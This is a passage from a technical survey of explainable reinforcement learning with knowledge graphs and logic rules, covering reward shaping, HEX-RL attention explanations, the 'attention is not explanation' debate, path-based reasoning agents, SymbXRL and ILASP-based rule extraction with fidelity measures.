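Most of the benefit from the mask or the shaping disappeared when the graph's edges were wrong, so the agents had gained from the graph's content. The benefit also depended on the task, and the graph made little difference in two environments without keys or doors.

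### Why a wrong graph can be harmless or harmful

Reward shaping starts from a potential Φ, a number that rises when the agent carries the key or sees an open door or the goal. Each item counts only if the graph contains the matching relation. At each step, the agent receives the bonus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. When the discounted bonuses for a whole game are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

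$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The last step holds because Syed's program sets Φ to 0 at the end of the game. Every way of playing from a given start therefore receives the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the best even if the graph is wrong. When Syed replaced the important triples with false ones, such as `(key, opens, green)`, PPO agents learned roughly as well as agents without a graph.

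This guarantee applies to the best policy, not to how easily an agent learns it. Even when the graph was correct, a simpler agent that stored its value estimates in a table learned much worse with shaping, and the area under its learning curve fell from 0.26 to 0.13.

A mask can rule out the best policy. Syed's mask blocks an interaction if the graph lists some objects that allow it but not the object in front of the agent. This is the closed-world assumption again, which treats missing facts as false. If the graph lists other things the agent can pick up but omits the key, the mask stops the agent from picking up the key. If the graph had no facts about picking things up, the mask would not block any pickups.

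Syed measured this in random play by counting the chances to pick up the key or open the door:

| Graph | All actions blocked | Essential actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 26.2% | 0% |
| Two of the three important triples | 21.9% | 28.6% |
| One of the three | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| None of the three | 14.3% | 81.6% |
| All three, but corrupted | 13.4% | 81.6% |

The bad graphs blocked fewer actions overall, but they blocked the ones the agent needed. With corrupted triples, the area under the learning curve was exactly 0. A softer mask, which discourages actions instead of forbidding them, raised the share of successful runs from 30% to 47% when the graph had one important triple, but lowered it from 100% to 89% when the graph was complete.

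### A fact in the graph may not affect the action

The extra inputs made no clear difference, whether the graph was right or wrong. They mostly repeated what the agent could already see, so networks may still benefit from graph facts. In a smaller test with 10 runs, a graph network trained together with the policy reached 0.585, compared with 0.37 without a graph. The difference was not statistically significant, and the same method didn't help in a larger DoorKey grid.

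These results show that an agent can receive a correct, relevant fact without benefiting from it, so a fact's presence in the graph is not evidence that it influenced the action. A mask makes part of the connection visible, because a person can trace a blocked action to a missing triple. But it does not explain how the network selects among the remaining actions.

Syed changed the information before training, as did Tuli and colleagues, so they measured whether it helped an agent learn. To find out whether a trained agent used a triple in a particular decision, one would need something closer to a deletion test. In *Zork1*, for example, one could correct `(windows, is, open)` and check whether Q\*BERT becomes more likely to climb through the window.

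## Explaining an action by the graph facts behind it

Peng and colleagues built HEX-RL, a text-game agent, to cite individual graph facts. It gives two kinds of explanation. An immediate explanation cites facts that were in the graph when the agent acted. A temporal explanation picks out the steps in a whole game that led to a goal.

HEX-RL builds its graph by asking a language model questions about the game's text, as Q\*BERT does, and divides the graph into sub-graphs, as SHA-KG does. The four sub-graphs cover object attributes, the objects the player carries, the objects in the room, and other information such as how locations connect.

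### From attention weights to a sentence

One part of the network encodes four pieces of text: the room description, the game's last response, the inventory and the previous command. A graph attention network encodes the full graph. The agent uses the graph to weight the pieces of text and adds the weighted text to the graph's vector, which gives a combined vector q. It then uses q to weight the nodes of the four sub-graphs, a step that Peng and colleagues call hierarchical attention. The policy receives the sum

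$$v = q + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \odot g'_i$$

where g′ᵢ encodes sub-graph i and αᵢ contains its attention weights.

Each node has one weight for each channel of the network. To produce an explanation, the program adds up each node's weights and keeps the k nodes with the highest totals. For example, if the node for an egg has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the node for a tree has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the totals are 1.2 and 0.8, so the egg ranks first. The program then uses fixed templates to turn the triples attached to the chosen nodes into sentences. A triple of the form `(player, has, object)` becomes "I have" followed by the object.

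In one example from *Zork1*, the agent has climbed a tree and found a jewelled egg in a nest. It enters the command "take egg", and the program cites the triple `(egg, is, interactable)`, worded as "egg is interactable". This is a sensible condition for taking something, but it doesn't explain why the agent took the egg instead of climbing down again.

In another example, the command is "open bottle", and the explanation is that the agent is in the kitchen, has the bottle, and can interact with it. Peng and colleagues list this as a success, although the room description places the bottle on the table. The agent may still have acted on the false fact that it had the bottle, in which case the explanation would correctly describe why it acted.

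The failed explanations printed in the paper look much like the successful ones. When the agent goes up from a forest path, the explanation is "tree is interactable". When it goes west from a room whose only mentioned door is to the north, the explanation is that the agent is in the rare books room. Peng and colleagues say such failures occur because the graph may not record the kind of fact that would explain the action, or may contain mistakes. But they judge an explanation by whether it gives a good reason for the action. Going west from that room looks like a poor move, so even a faithful explanation of it may well sound unsatisfactory.

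### Steps that earn nothing at the time

Attention has a further limit in long games because it can only weight facts already in the graph. In *Zork1*, the agent gets no reward for picking up the lamp, but will need it later in a dark cellar. When the agent picks up the lamp, its graph describes the lamp and the places it has seen so far, which may not include the cellar. "Lamp is interactable" would again be true, but would not explain why the agent took the lamp.

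For temporal explanations, Peng and colleagues therefore saved 300 games played by the trained agent, including every state, action, graph and critic estimate. Three filters then reduce a game to its key steps.

The first, which they call a Bayesian filter, estimates how often step A occurs in games that contain step B:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{C(A \cap B)}{C(B)}$$

Here C counts occurrences in the saved games. The agent can't open the egg without taking it first, so P(take egg | open egg) is 1, and the program gives "open egg" as the reason for "take egg". The filter starts from the goal and works backwards through steps linked by a probability above 0.5.

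A high probability can also come from habit. If the agent opens the mailbox at the start of every game, P(open mailbox | open egg) is also 1, although the mailbox has nothing to do with the egg. The other two filters remove some of these accidental links.

The second filter uses CALM, a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games. The program gives CALM the earlier step and the later situation, and keeps the later step only if the action taken there is among the model's top 20 suggestions. The third filter keeps steps that share an object or a location, that earned a reward, or that had a large positive or negative critic value.

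Only the critic value comes from inside the agent. CALM selects steps that a human player would likely take, and Peng and colleagues chose it partly because it might make the explanations more natural. If an agent wins by an unusual route, the explanation could therefore leave out the unusual steps.

In the egg example, the filters cut a game excerpt from five actions to two, going up the tree and taking the egg. In a game called *library*, where the goal is to take a book from a locked room, they cut six actions to three. They correctly drop a detour through the computer lab, but they also drop a necessary step, unlocking the door with the key, so the explanation starts with the agent opening the door.

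The filters fail when there are many ways to reach the same place. In one excerpt, the agent takes eight actions to reach and open a window. The explanation contains only the last action, because the agent had arrived by so many routes in the saved games that no earlier step was common enough to pass the filters.

### Game scores and human judgments

HEX-RL played nine games from Jericho, a collection of text games written for people. The table gives the percentage of the maximum score, averaged over the games. The average column covers the last 100 episodes of each run, and the other column uses the best score the agent reached:

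| Agent | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| SHA-KG | 27.2% | 33.1% |
| KG-A2C | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| Q\*BERT | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| HEX-RL, rewarded for game score | 27.2% | 33.9% |
| HEX-RL, also rewarded for new facts | 28.2% | 35.8% |

The explanations cost little in performance, though HEX-RL's average is slightly lower than Q\*BERT's. Most of the difference comes from *library*, *pentari* and *Zork1*.

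To test the immediate explanations, Peng and colleagues recruited 40 people who were mostly unfamiliar with the games. They prepared 60 pairs of explanations from three games. In each pair, one explanation cited graph facts and the other quoted the part of the game's text with the highest attention. Each participant read ten pairs and chose which explanation in each pair gave them more confidence that the agent had made the right choice, which seemed more like human thinking, and which made the choice easier to understand. At least five people judged each pair.

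Most judgments favoured the graph facts on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant. Participants who preferred the quotations found them intuitive but often incoherent, and described the graph sentences as more robotic. Answers to the three questions were closely correlated (0.67 to 0.89), so the study may have measured something closer to one general impression than three separate qualities.

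In a second study, people read a game excerpt and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Temporal explanations scored about the same as immediate ones for confidence, human-likeness, understandability and ease of reading. The temporal explanations scored significantly higher on whether the reader could see why the agent took this sequence of actions, given its goal.

Peng and colleagues then tested the filters with 30 more participants. Adding CALM to the Bayesian filter improved ratings for confidence and understandability, and adding the third filter improved all three of the original ratings. They conclude that all three filters are necessary for coherent explanations, which is reasonable if the aim is explanations that people prefer.

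None of these questions measures faithfulness. The participants saw the text, the action and the explanation, but could not check what had happened inside the network. Sensible reasons written by hand for each action would probably have scored at least as well, despite having no connection to the agent. On the question about confidence, an explanation even scores better if it makes a bad move look right.

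The second study asked people whether they were confident of matching the agent's score by following the explanation. It could have tested this directly by having them play, which would probably have exposed the missing key in *library*. Such a test would show whether the explanation contained enough information to be useful, though not whether it was faithful.

### From high attention to a cause

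Peng and colleagues describe the cited triples as the facts that most influenced the agent's choice. Concluding from a node's high attention that a fact caused the action requires several further premises, and HEX-RL's design makes each of them doubtful.

The weight has to be for the specific fact that the explanation cites, but the program scores nodes, and a node may have several triples. If a location has paths to the north, east and west, a high weight for the location doesn't identify one of those paths.

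The node's vector also has to carry information mainly about that node. The graph attention network mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours before HEX-RL calculates its hierarchical weights. Suppose the egg's node has a weight of 0.6, but 70% of its vector came from the node for the forest. On a simple count, the forest accounts for 0.42 of the weight and the egg for only 0.18.

A large weight must make a large difference to the sum v, but the size of that difference also depends on the length of the vector being weighted. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4.

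The weighted sub-graphs explain an action only if the action depends on them. In the formula above, the agent adds them to q, which already contains the text and the full graph. Information about the egg therefore reaches the policy through the room description, the full graph and the sub-graphs. The policy might choose "take egg" because of the description and still choose it with the sub-graphs removed.

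Finally, a fact explains an action only if the agent would probably have acted differently without it. Attention weights can't establish this because they describe a single pass through the network, with no comparison to a changed input. Other facts might have been enough to produce the same action, as with the overlapping rules in GetOut.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers in natural language processing had already debated this inference. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read text in both directions and then weighted the words using attention. The tasks included judging film reviews, classifying news and answering questions.

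They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and the change in output when the word is left out. For film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For sorting posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. The two other measures agreed with each other considerably better than with attention.

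Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network the same. In one negative review, most of the attention was on the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if such different weights give the same result, a picture of the original weights can't show which words were responsible.

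There were exceptions. When a network detected diabetes in hospital notes, changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. Attention also matched gradients much better, at about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler network that encoded each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect the problem is that, after a network has read the whole sentence, the vector at one word's position may contain information from all the other words. HEX-RL's graph network mixes information between nodes in a similar way.

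Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but rejected the argument from altered weights. The parts of a network that compute attention are trained together with the rest, so weights inserted from outside may be ones the network would never produce. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, which gave them a great deal of freedom in choosing them. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

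"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes stricter tests. One is to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. If performance stays the same, the task doesn't need attention, and the weights are a poor source of explanations. On one set of news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while on a diabetes dataset it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights and 0.404 with equal ones, so the trained weights contained some information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also succeeded in training whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. However, these weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's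 had, and the simpler network scored only 0.503 with them on the diabetes task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may provide a plausible explanation, but that their results are reason for caution about treating it as the one faithful explanation. HEX-RL's claim about influence requires a faithful explanation, but the human studies tested only plausibility.

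Comparing scores on Jericho also gives a rough version of the equal-weights test. Q\*BERT builds its graph in a similar way but has no hierarchical attention, and it scored slightly higher on average than HEX-RL. Good play in these games apparently doesn't require hierarchical attention, which supplies HEX-RL's explanations. A trained HEX-RL agent may still rely on it, so the scores are a reason to test the agent but don't refute its explanations.

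Later work has not settled the dispute. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods, such as gradients, exist for that purpose. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agreed well with other importance measures, and found that showing people the attention scores still did not improve their trust in the model or their reliance on it. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes the question as still contested and therefore treats attention in graph networks with caution.

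### Attention in graph networks

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. They studied networks that classify nodes in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Earlier researchers had usually scored an edge by averaging its attention weights over the network's layers. Shin and colleagues instead follow each route by which information from the edge reaches the node being classified, multiply the attention weights along that route, and add up the products.

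In their example, an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information from the first layer must pass through another connection with a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. The second layer contributes 0.25 directly. The total is 0.475, while the simple average of the two weights is 0.575. The average overstates the first layer's contribution because it doesn't account for the weight of the later connection.

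To check the scores, they suppressed one edge at a time inside the trained network and measured how much its confidence fell. The table shows how well each score correlated with that fall on Cora, a set of linked research papers. GATv2 is the revised network that Brody and Alon proposed:

| Network | Averaged attention | Attention followed along routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, two layers | 0.18 | 0.85 |
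| Original, three layers | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| GATv2, two layers | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GATv2, three layers | 0.02 | 0.17 |

So attention in the original network contains information about influence, but the usual way of reading it loses most of that information. With GATv2, even the corrected score is a poor measure of the size of the effect. It still identified very well which edges would change the predicted category, reaching 0.96 for two layers, where guessing would give 0.5.

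HEX-RL's explanations use only the weights from the last attention step, without tracing them back through the graph network, so in this respect they resemble the uncorrected scores. Multiplying the weights back along each route might improve the explanations, but q would still reach the policy separately.

Other tests have had positive results. In *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026), removing the neighbour with the highest learned weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one on one dataset, though the effect was weaker on another. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) removed parts of pictures from a graph attention network, and the network's confidence fell faster when the parts with high attention were removed first. High attention can be a good guide to influence,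 but its quality varies so much between networks and datasets that each agent needs its own test.

### A deletion test for HEX-RL

To run a deletion test on the explanation for taking the egg, a researcher would freeze the trained agent, record the probability of "take egg", delete `(egg, is, interactable)` and run the policy again in the same state. The effect of a fact f is

$$\Delta(f) = \pi(a \mid G, o) - \pi(a \mid G \setminus \{f\}, o)$$

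where a is the action, G the graph and o the text. Suppose the probability is 0.80 at first and 0.35 without the cited fact, while deleting a random fact leaves it at 0.78 on average. That would be good evidence that the fact mattered. If it stayed at 0.78 in both cases, the explanation would have cited a fact that made almost no difference.

HEX-RL, like KG-A2C, uses its graph to mask commands, so deleting the egg's node altogether would make "take egg" impossible even if the network had not used the egg's attributes. The researcher should therefore keep the list of allowed words unchanged and edit only the graph that the network receives as input. The researcher should also delete the fact from both the full graph and the sub-graph.

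The room description still mentions the egg, and the text encoder carries information over from earlier steps. It would be useful to run the test with the graph fact removed, with the sentence about the egg removed, and with both removed. If the agent takes the egg in the first two cases but not in the third, either source was enough, and an explanation that cites only the graph is incomplete.

A complementary test keeps the cited facts and deletes the rest of the graph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives a common measure, the difference between the network's probability for an answer on the full graph and its probability on the cited facts alone. A value near 0 means the cited facts are enough to reproduce the prediction.

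Deletion can also mislead, because the altered graph may be unlike any the agent saw in training, and a large drop could then be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Shin and colleagues reduced this problem by weakening an edge's attention inside the network instead of removing the edge. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which explains predictions of missing facts in knowledge graphs, adjusts its evaluation for how much an altered graph differs from ordinary ones. For HEX-RL, one could replace the fact with another that often appears in similar rooms, instead of deleting it.

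A convincing comparison should cover hundreds of states, including those where the explanation sounds wrong. If facts with high attention consistently have larger effects than other facts, the explanations are at least partly faithful. Peng and colleagues did not report such a test.

Temporal explanations need a different intervention. A researcher could stop the agent from taking the lamp and see whether it still gets past the cellar, or take away the key in *library* and see whether it still reaches the book. This would show which steps the goal required, but not that the agent took the lamp because of the cellar, since an agent may pick up everything it finds.

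### Paths as explanations

Some agents' actions are more closely tied to the graph because the agents move through the graph itself. In *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer*, Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2017) trained an agent called MINERVA to answer questions by walking from node to node. To find who shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Malala Yousafzai, it can start at her node, follow the award relation to the 2014 prize, and then follow another relation to Kailash Satyarthi.

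At each node, the agent can follow any outgoing edge or stay put. A neural network chooses among these actions, using the question and the path so far. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it finishes at the right answer and 0 otherwise. Das and colleagues present the resulting path as an interpretable record of where the answer came from.

Such a path faithfully records the edges the agent followed, whereas the facts HEX-RL cites may not be the ones its agent used. But the path doesn't explain why the network chose one edge over another. The reward also depends only on the last node, so any route that tends to end at the right answer is rewarded as much as a logical one.

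In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that many paths are poor justifications for their answers. In one example, an agent correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Its path went from Connors to the city where he was born or died, then to someone else connected with that city, and then to that person's manner of death. Natural causes are the most common manner of death, so a path like this often leads to the right answer without giving any reason for it.

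When Lv and colleagues checked paths by hand, they judged more than 60% unreasonable. To compare systems, they grouped about 16 million paths into 96,019 general rules and had people rate examples of the more reliable ones as reasonable, partly reasonable or unreasonable. The final score multiplies the share of questions for which a system finds a path to the right answer by the average rating of its best paths:

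| System | Path found | Average rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| RuleGuider, the best walking agent | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| AnyBURL, a program that finds rules | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Best available path every time | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The last row shows that better paths were often available. RuleGuider did better than the other walking agents partly because its reward takes into account how reliable AnyBURL's rules are.

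These ratings measure whether a path is a good argument, not whether it is faithful. The path to "natural causes" may accurately reflect a statistical shortcut that the agent learned, in which case it is useful because it reveals a bad reason. A more sensible path added afterwards would get a higher rating but hide the problem.

### Whether the answer depended on the path

Recommender systems also use paths as explanations. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes PGPR, a reinforcement learning agent that searches for paths through a knowledge graph and uses them to choose products and explain the choice. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) attributes a "structured and causal character" to such paths, though whether they are causal depends on how the system uses them.

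Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, tested a recommender that receives many paths at once and weights them by attention. When they trained it ten times, only 16% of the sampled paths kept nearly the same weight. When they added an irrelevant path, its attention weight did not set it apart from the rest. A customer could therefore get a different explanation for the same recommendation after routine retraining. The unstable weights may still be faithful, because each newly trained model might rely on different paths.

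A more direct test fed only the selected paths back into the recommender and measured how far its score moved from the original. Li and colleagues compared attention with random selection and with their own method, which looks for small changes to the paths that lower the score as much as possible. These are the mean squared errors, where lower is better:

| Data | Random paths | Paths chosen by attention | Paths chosen by altering nodes |
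|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.261 |
| Car products | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.001 |
| Toys and games | 0.337 | 0.263 | 0.004 |
| Films | 0.492 | 0.045 | 0.0007 |

Attention did well for films but no better than chance for car products. Li and colleagues' method has an advantage in this comparison because it selects paths by their effect on the score, and it kept more paths than attention did on three of the four datasets. Still, the results show that measuring a path's effect directly can be much more reliable than reading its attention weight.

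With language models, a path may not even show that the system used the graph. *KG-TRACES* (2025) trained a model to write out chains of triples before answering. The model still answered better than ordinary language models when it had no access to the graph and wrote the triples from memory. A reader who saw only the chain couldn't tell whether the triples came from the graph or from the model's memory.

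*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by sorting answers by source. An answer may come entirely from operations on the graph, from partial graph results that the model completed with its own knowledge, or from the model's memory alone. A correct answer could have come from any of the three.

Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, removed some of the ambiguity by restricting small language models to choosing the next edge or stopping. They scored both the final answer and how well the model followed the path implied by the question. The model with the most correct answers was not always the best at following the path.

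*KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes a node, an edge or part of a path from the facts given to a language model and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the path shown as the explanation was not necessary for it. The model may have learned the answer in training or found it through another fact.

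## Logical descriptions of agents trained without logic

Most trained agents contain neither rules nor a knowledge graph, but researchers can still record what such an agent does and look for logical statements that fit the record. These statements can look just like the rules in Jiang and Luo's policy, where deleting a rule may change how the agent acts. Deleting a statement from a description has no such effect, because the agent's neural network never used it. The description can therefore be wrong about the agent, so researchers need evidence that it is accurate, which they don't need for a policy made of rules.

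NUDGE searches for rules that agree with a neural policy, and Garrido-Merchán copied rules from trained networks, but both then used the rules in place of the networks to choose actions. Saulières counts 34 works that fit a readable model to an opaque policy. Half use decision trees and only two use rules.

### Turning network measurements into symbols

*SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural agents that manage mobile networks. One divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among three kinds of traffic (high-speed data, messages from many small devices, and urgent messages) and picks one of three scheduling policies for each. It ran in the Colosseum network emulator. The other decides which of seven users to serve at the same time through a large array of antennas. Its data came from indoor radio measurements, with users moving at low or high speed.

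The SymbXRL system first translates numbers into first-order terms. A continuous measurement becomes a predicate for its direction of change (`inc`, `dec` or `const`), applied to the measurement's name and the quartile of its new value. Suppose a quarter of the data rates so far were above 9 megabits per second. A rise from 6 to 12 then becomes `inc(rate, Q4)`. So does a rise from 10 to 40, because the symbols don't record the size of the change. SymbXRL updates the quartiles as data arrive, so a rate of 12 may belong to Q4 at first and to Q3 later.

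SymbXRL then counts how often the symbolic states and actions occur, separately and together. It also draws what Duttagupta and colleagues call a knowledge graph, in which each node is a symbolic action and each arrow leads to the action that came next. As triples, its entries would all have the form (action, followed by, action). The graph therefore describes the agent's behavior rather than facts about the world, which the graphs of text-game agents record. SymbXRL does not learn if-then rules that predict an action from a state.

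The counts can still reveal design problems. Duttagupta and colleagues trained one version of the first agent with rewards that favoured high-speed data and another with rewards that favoured urgent messages. The second version's queue of urgent messages was only slightly shorter than the first's, so changing the reward weights was apparently not enough. They also compared two training methods for the antenna agent. With DQN, the agent chose to serve the largest number of users from one group 58% of the time, and it repeated that choice with a probability of 90%. With a method that keeps the choice of action more random, the agent often switched between larger and smaller numbers of users.

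SymbXRL's graphs are much smaller than those of EXPLORA, an earlier tool that works with the raw numbers. They need 180 nodes instead of 31,752 for the first agent, and 75 instead of 128 for the second. But the nodes represent different things. EXPLORA's 31,752 nodes are joint decisions, the 1,176 ways to split 50 blocks among three kinds of traffic multiplied by 27 combinations of scheduling policies. SymbXRL's 180 nodes are 60 symbolic actions for each of the three kinds of traffic, so the smaller graph doesn't show which choices the agent made together, such as taking blocks from one kind of traffic to give them to another.

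### Steering an agent with its own record

Operators can also use the symbols to change the agent's actions. When the agent proposes an action, the program looks for similar past states and substitutes an action that earned a higher reward in them. In ten test episodes, this raised the antenna agent's total reward by a median of 11.76%. METIS, an earlier method based on decision trees, raised it by 0.07%.

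An operator can also give the agent orders in the same notation, such as not to serve user 6. Removing user 6 from the agent's choices lowered the total reward, but when SymbXRL substituted the best-rewarded past action that left out user 6, the reward rose above that of the unsteered agent. With steering, an agent trained for 68 episodes ended a test with more reward than an unsteered agent trained for 205, which had taken almost 14 hours longer to train.

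These gains show that a record of past rewards can improve decisions. They do not show that the symbols explain the network's original choice, because the replacement depends on what worked before, not on how the network chose its action. Duttagupta and colleagues judged the explanations for compactness and clarity, and report no fidelity score or user study.

### Learning rules from traces

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract if-then rules. They use ILASP, a program that learns rules for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver computes which sets of facts satisfy all the rules. A person first chooses the predicates. Each recorded step then becomes an example with three parts. In a traffic simulation, one example might be:

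```
state:      obs_is_close(3, 20), same_lane(3)
taken:      slower
not taken:  idle, faster
```

Here vehicle 3 is less than 20 units away in the agent's lane, and the agent slowed down. ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that derives the action taken from the facts of each state, and none of the other actions. One rule that it learned in a warehouse game is:

```
right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east, V1); ego(g).
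```

The semicolons stand for "and". The agent turns right if it is carrying a shelf that is due for delivery and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east.

### Four measures, worked on an invented example

Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for such rules. Suppose a neural agent plays GetOut, and someone has learned this description from its play:

```
jump(agent)  :- enemy(close).
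right(agent) :- holding(nothing), key(right).
right(agent) :- holding(key), door(right).
```

In ten new steps, the agent holds nothing and the door is always to the right:

| Steps | Enemy | Key | Agent's action | Actions the rules derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | far | right | right | right |
| 1 | far | left | right | none |
| 2 | close | right | jump | jump, right |
| 3 | close | right | right | jump, right |

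The activation rate of an action a is the share of the steps with that action in which the rules also derive it:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\#\{t : a_t = a,\ a \in H(s_t)\}}{\#\{t : a_t = a\}}$$

H(s) is the set of actions that the rules derive in state s. The agent went right eight times, and the rules derived `right` in seven of those steps (88%). It jumped twice, and the rules derived `jump` both times (100%).

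The rules also derived `jump` in three steps in which the agent did not jump. The activation rate does not count these errors, so a rule that recommended jumping in every state would also score 100%. ILASP discourages such rules during learning, because each example lists the actions not taken.

Fidelity does count these errors. Qian and colleagues define it as the share of states in which the readable model and the original policy choose the same action:

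$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{readable}}(s) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s)\}$$

Applying it here requires deciding what the rules recommend when they imply both actions. If jumping takes priority, the rules match the agent in six of the ten steps, so their fidelity is 60%, far below both activation rates.

Feature coverage is the share of all the atoms in the rule bodies that use a given feature:

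$$\phi(f) = \frac{\text{number of body atoms that use } f}{\text{number of body atoms}}$$

The three bodies contain five atoms. Two of them use `holding`, so its coverage is 40%. The enemy, the key and the door have 20% each.

Coverage describes the written rules as a whole and is the same in every state, so it can't replace an input-importance score for a single decision. When an enemy comes close and the description recommends jumping, the enemy's distance is the only condition that matters, but its coverage is still 20%. What the agent is holding has 40% coverage, even though the jumping rule doesn't use it. Coverage also depends on how the rules are worded. If someone splits the first rule into one for enemies on the left and one for enemies on the right, the enemy's coverage rises to two atoms in six, or 33%, although the rules still recommend the same actions.

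The other two measures compare two sets of rules. Syntactic distance asks how many rule bodies they share for an action:

$$\lambda(a) = 1 - \frac{|B_1(a) \cap B_2(a)|}{|B_1(a) \cup B_2(a)|}$$

Here B₁(a) and B₂(a) are the bodies of the rules for action a in each set. Suppose a second description has the same rules, except that the last one is `right(agent) :- door(right)`. The two descriptions share one of three different bodies for `right`, so the distance is 0.67. The distance for `jump` is 0, so the average is 0.33.

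Semantic distance compares the actions that the rules derive in a state:

$$\delta(s) = 1 - \frac{|H_1(s) \cap H_2(s)|}{|H_1(s) \cup H_2(s)|}$$

The two descriptions derive the same actions in nine of the ten steps. In the step with the key on the left, only the second derives `right`, so the distance there is 1. The average distance over all ten steps is 0.1.

Veronese and colleagues write that a low syntactic distance between two policies means that they rely on the same features. Policies that rely on the same features can still have a high distance, because the formula compares whole rule bodies. It counts two rules as completely different even if they differ only in a threshold, such as 1 instead of 2.

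### Results in traffic, a warehouse and a guarding game

Veronese and colleagues tested the measures on a car crossing a busy junction, two robots fetching shelves in a warehouse, and a game in which two agents guard a landmark from an adversary. They learned rules at several points in training, using ten training runs for the warehouse and five for the guarding game.

The activation rate of the warehouse rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30%. The rate levelled off before the return did, which Veronese and colleagues take as a sign that the agents' behavior had already settled. But even the best rules did not derive most of the actions the robots took, so they describe these agents very incompletely.

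The rate rose considerably for loading a shelf but barely changed for moving and turning. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because loading has one clear purpose, while a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. The vocabulary may be another cause, since it covers what the robot carries and where the shelves, delivery points and other robot are, but not which way the robot is facing. If `north` and `east` are fixed compass directions, no rule in this vocabulary can properly express when to turn.

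In the warehouse rules, the coverage of `good_shelf` increased during training, while that of `goal` fell from 25% to 20%. The researchers also scrambled each feature's values, for example by changing "carrying a good shelf" to "carrying a bad shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. Scrambling what the robot carried or where the good shelves were lowered the rate most. Scrambling the other robot's position lowered it least, so they suggest dropping that predicate. This test comes closer to measuring importance than coverage does, but it compares the altered facts with actions that the robots took in the original states. It therefore shows how much the rules depend on a feature, not how much the network does.

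The two robots' rules became more similar in meaning for every action except turning right, although their syntactic distance hardly fell. In the guarding game, the guards' rules differed from each other nearly as much as from the adversary's, probably because each guard covered a different landmark. The distances kept changing after the returns had levelled off, so agents may keep changing how they act without increasing their returns.

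### Matching the behavior but not the cause

In nine of the ten invented GetOut steps, the key and the door were both to the right. According to the description, the agent goes right to reach the key. But it might be going right to reach the door, or going right in every state. The agent still went right in the one step with the key on the left, which supports these alternatives. Without that step, the record would have given no reason to doubt the rule. A description can therefore match an agent's actions in every recorded state and still cite a fact that has no effect on the network's choices.

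Researchers can test for this error by choosing states in which the competing explanations disagree. They could put the key and the door on opposite sides, run the trained network and count how often the rules predict its action. If the rules and the network agree in 300 randomly chosen states in a row, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to states chosen in the same way.

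If the rules matched the network in every possible state, they would also give the correct sufficient and contrastive reasons, since these depend only on which action follows from which inputs. The rules could still differ completely from the calculation inside the network. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know what would have changed the action, but it does to someone who wants to repair the network, because editing the rules does not change the network.

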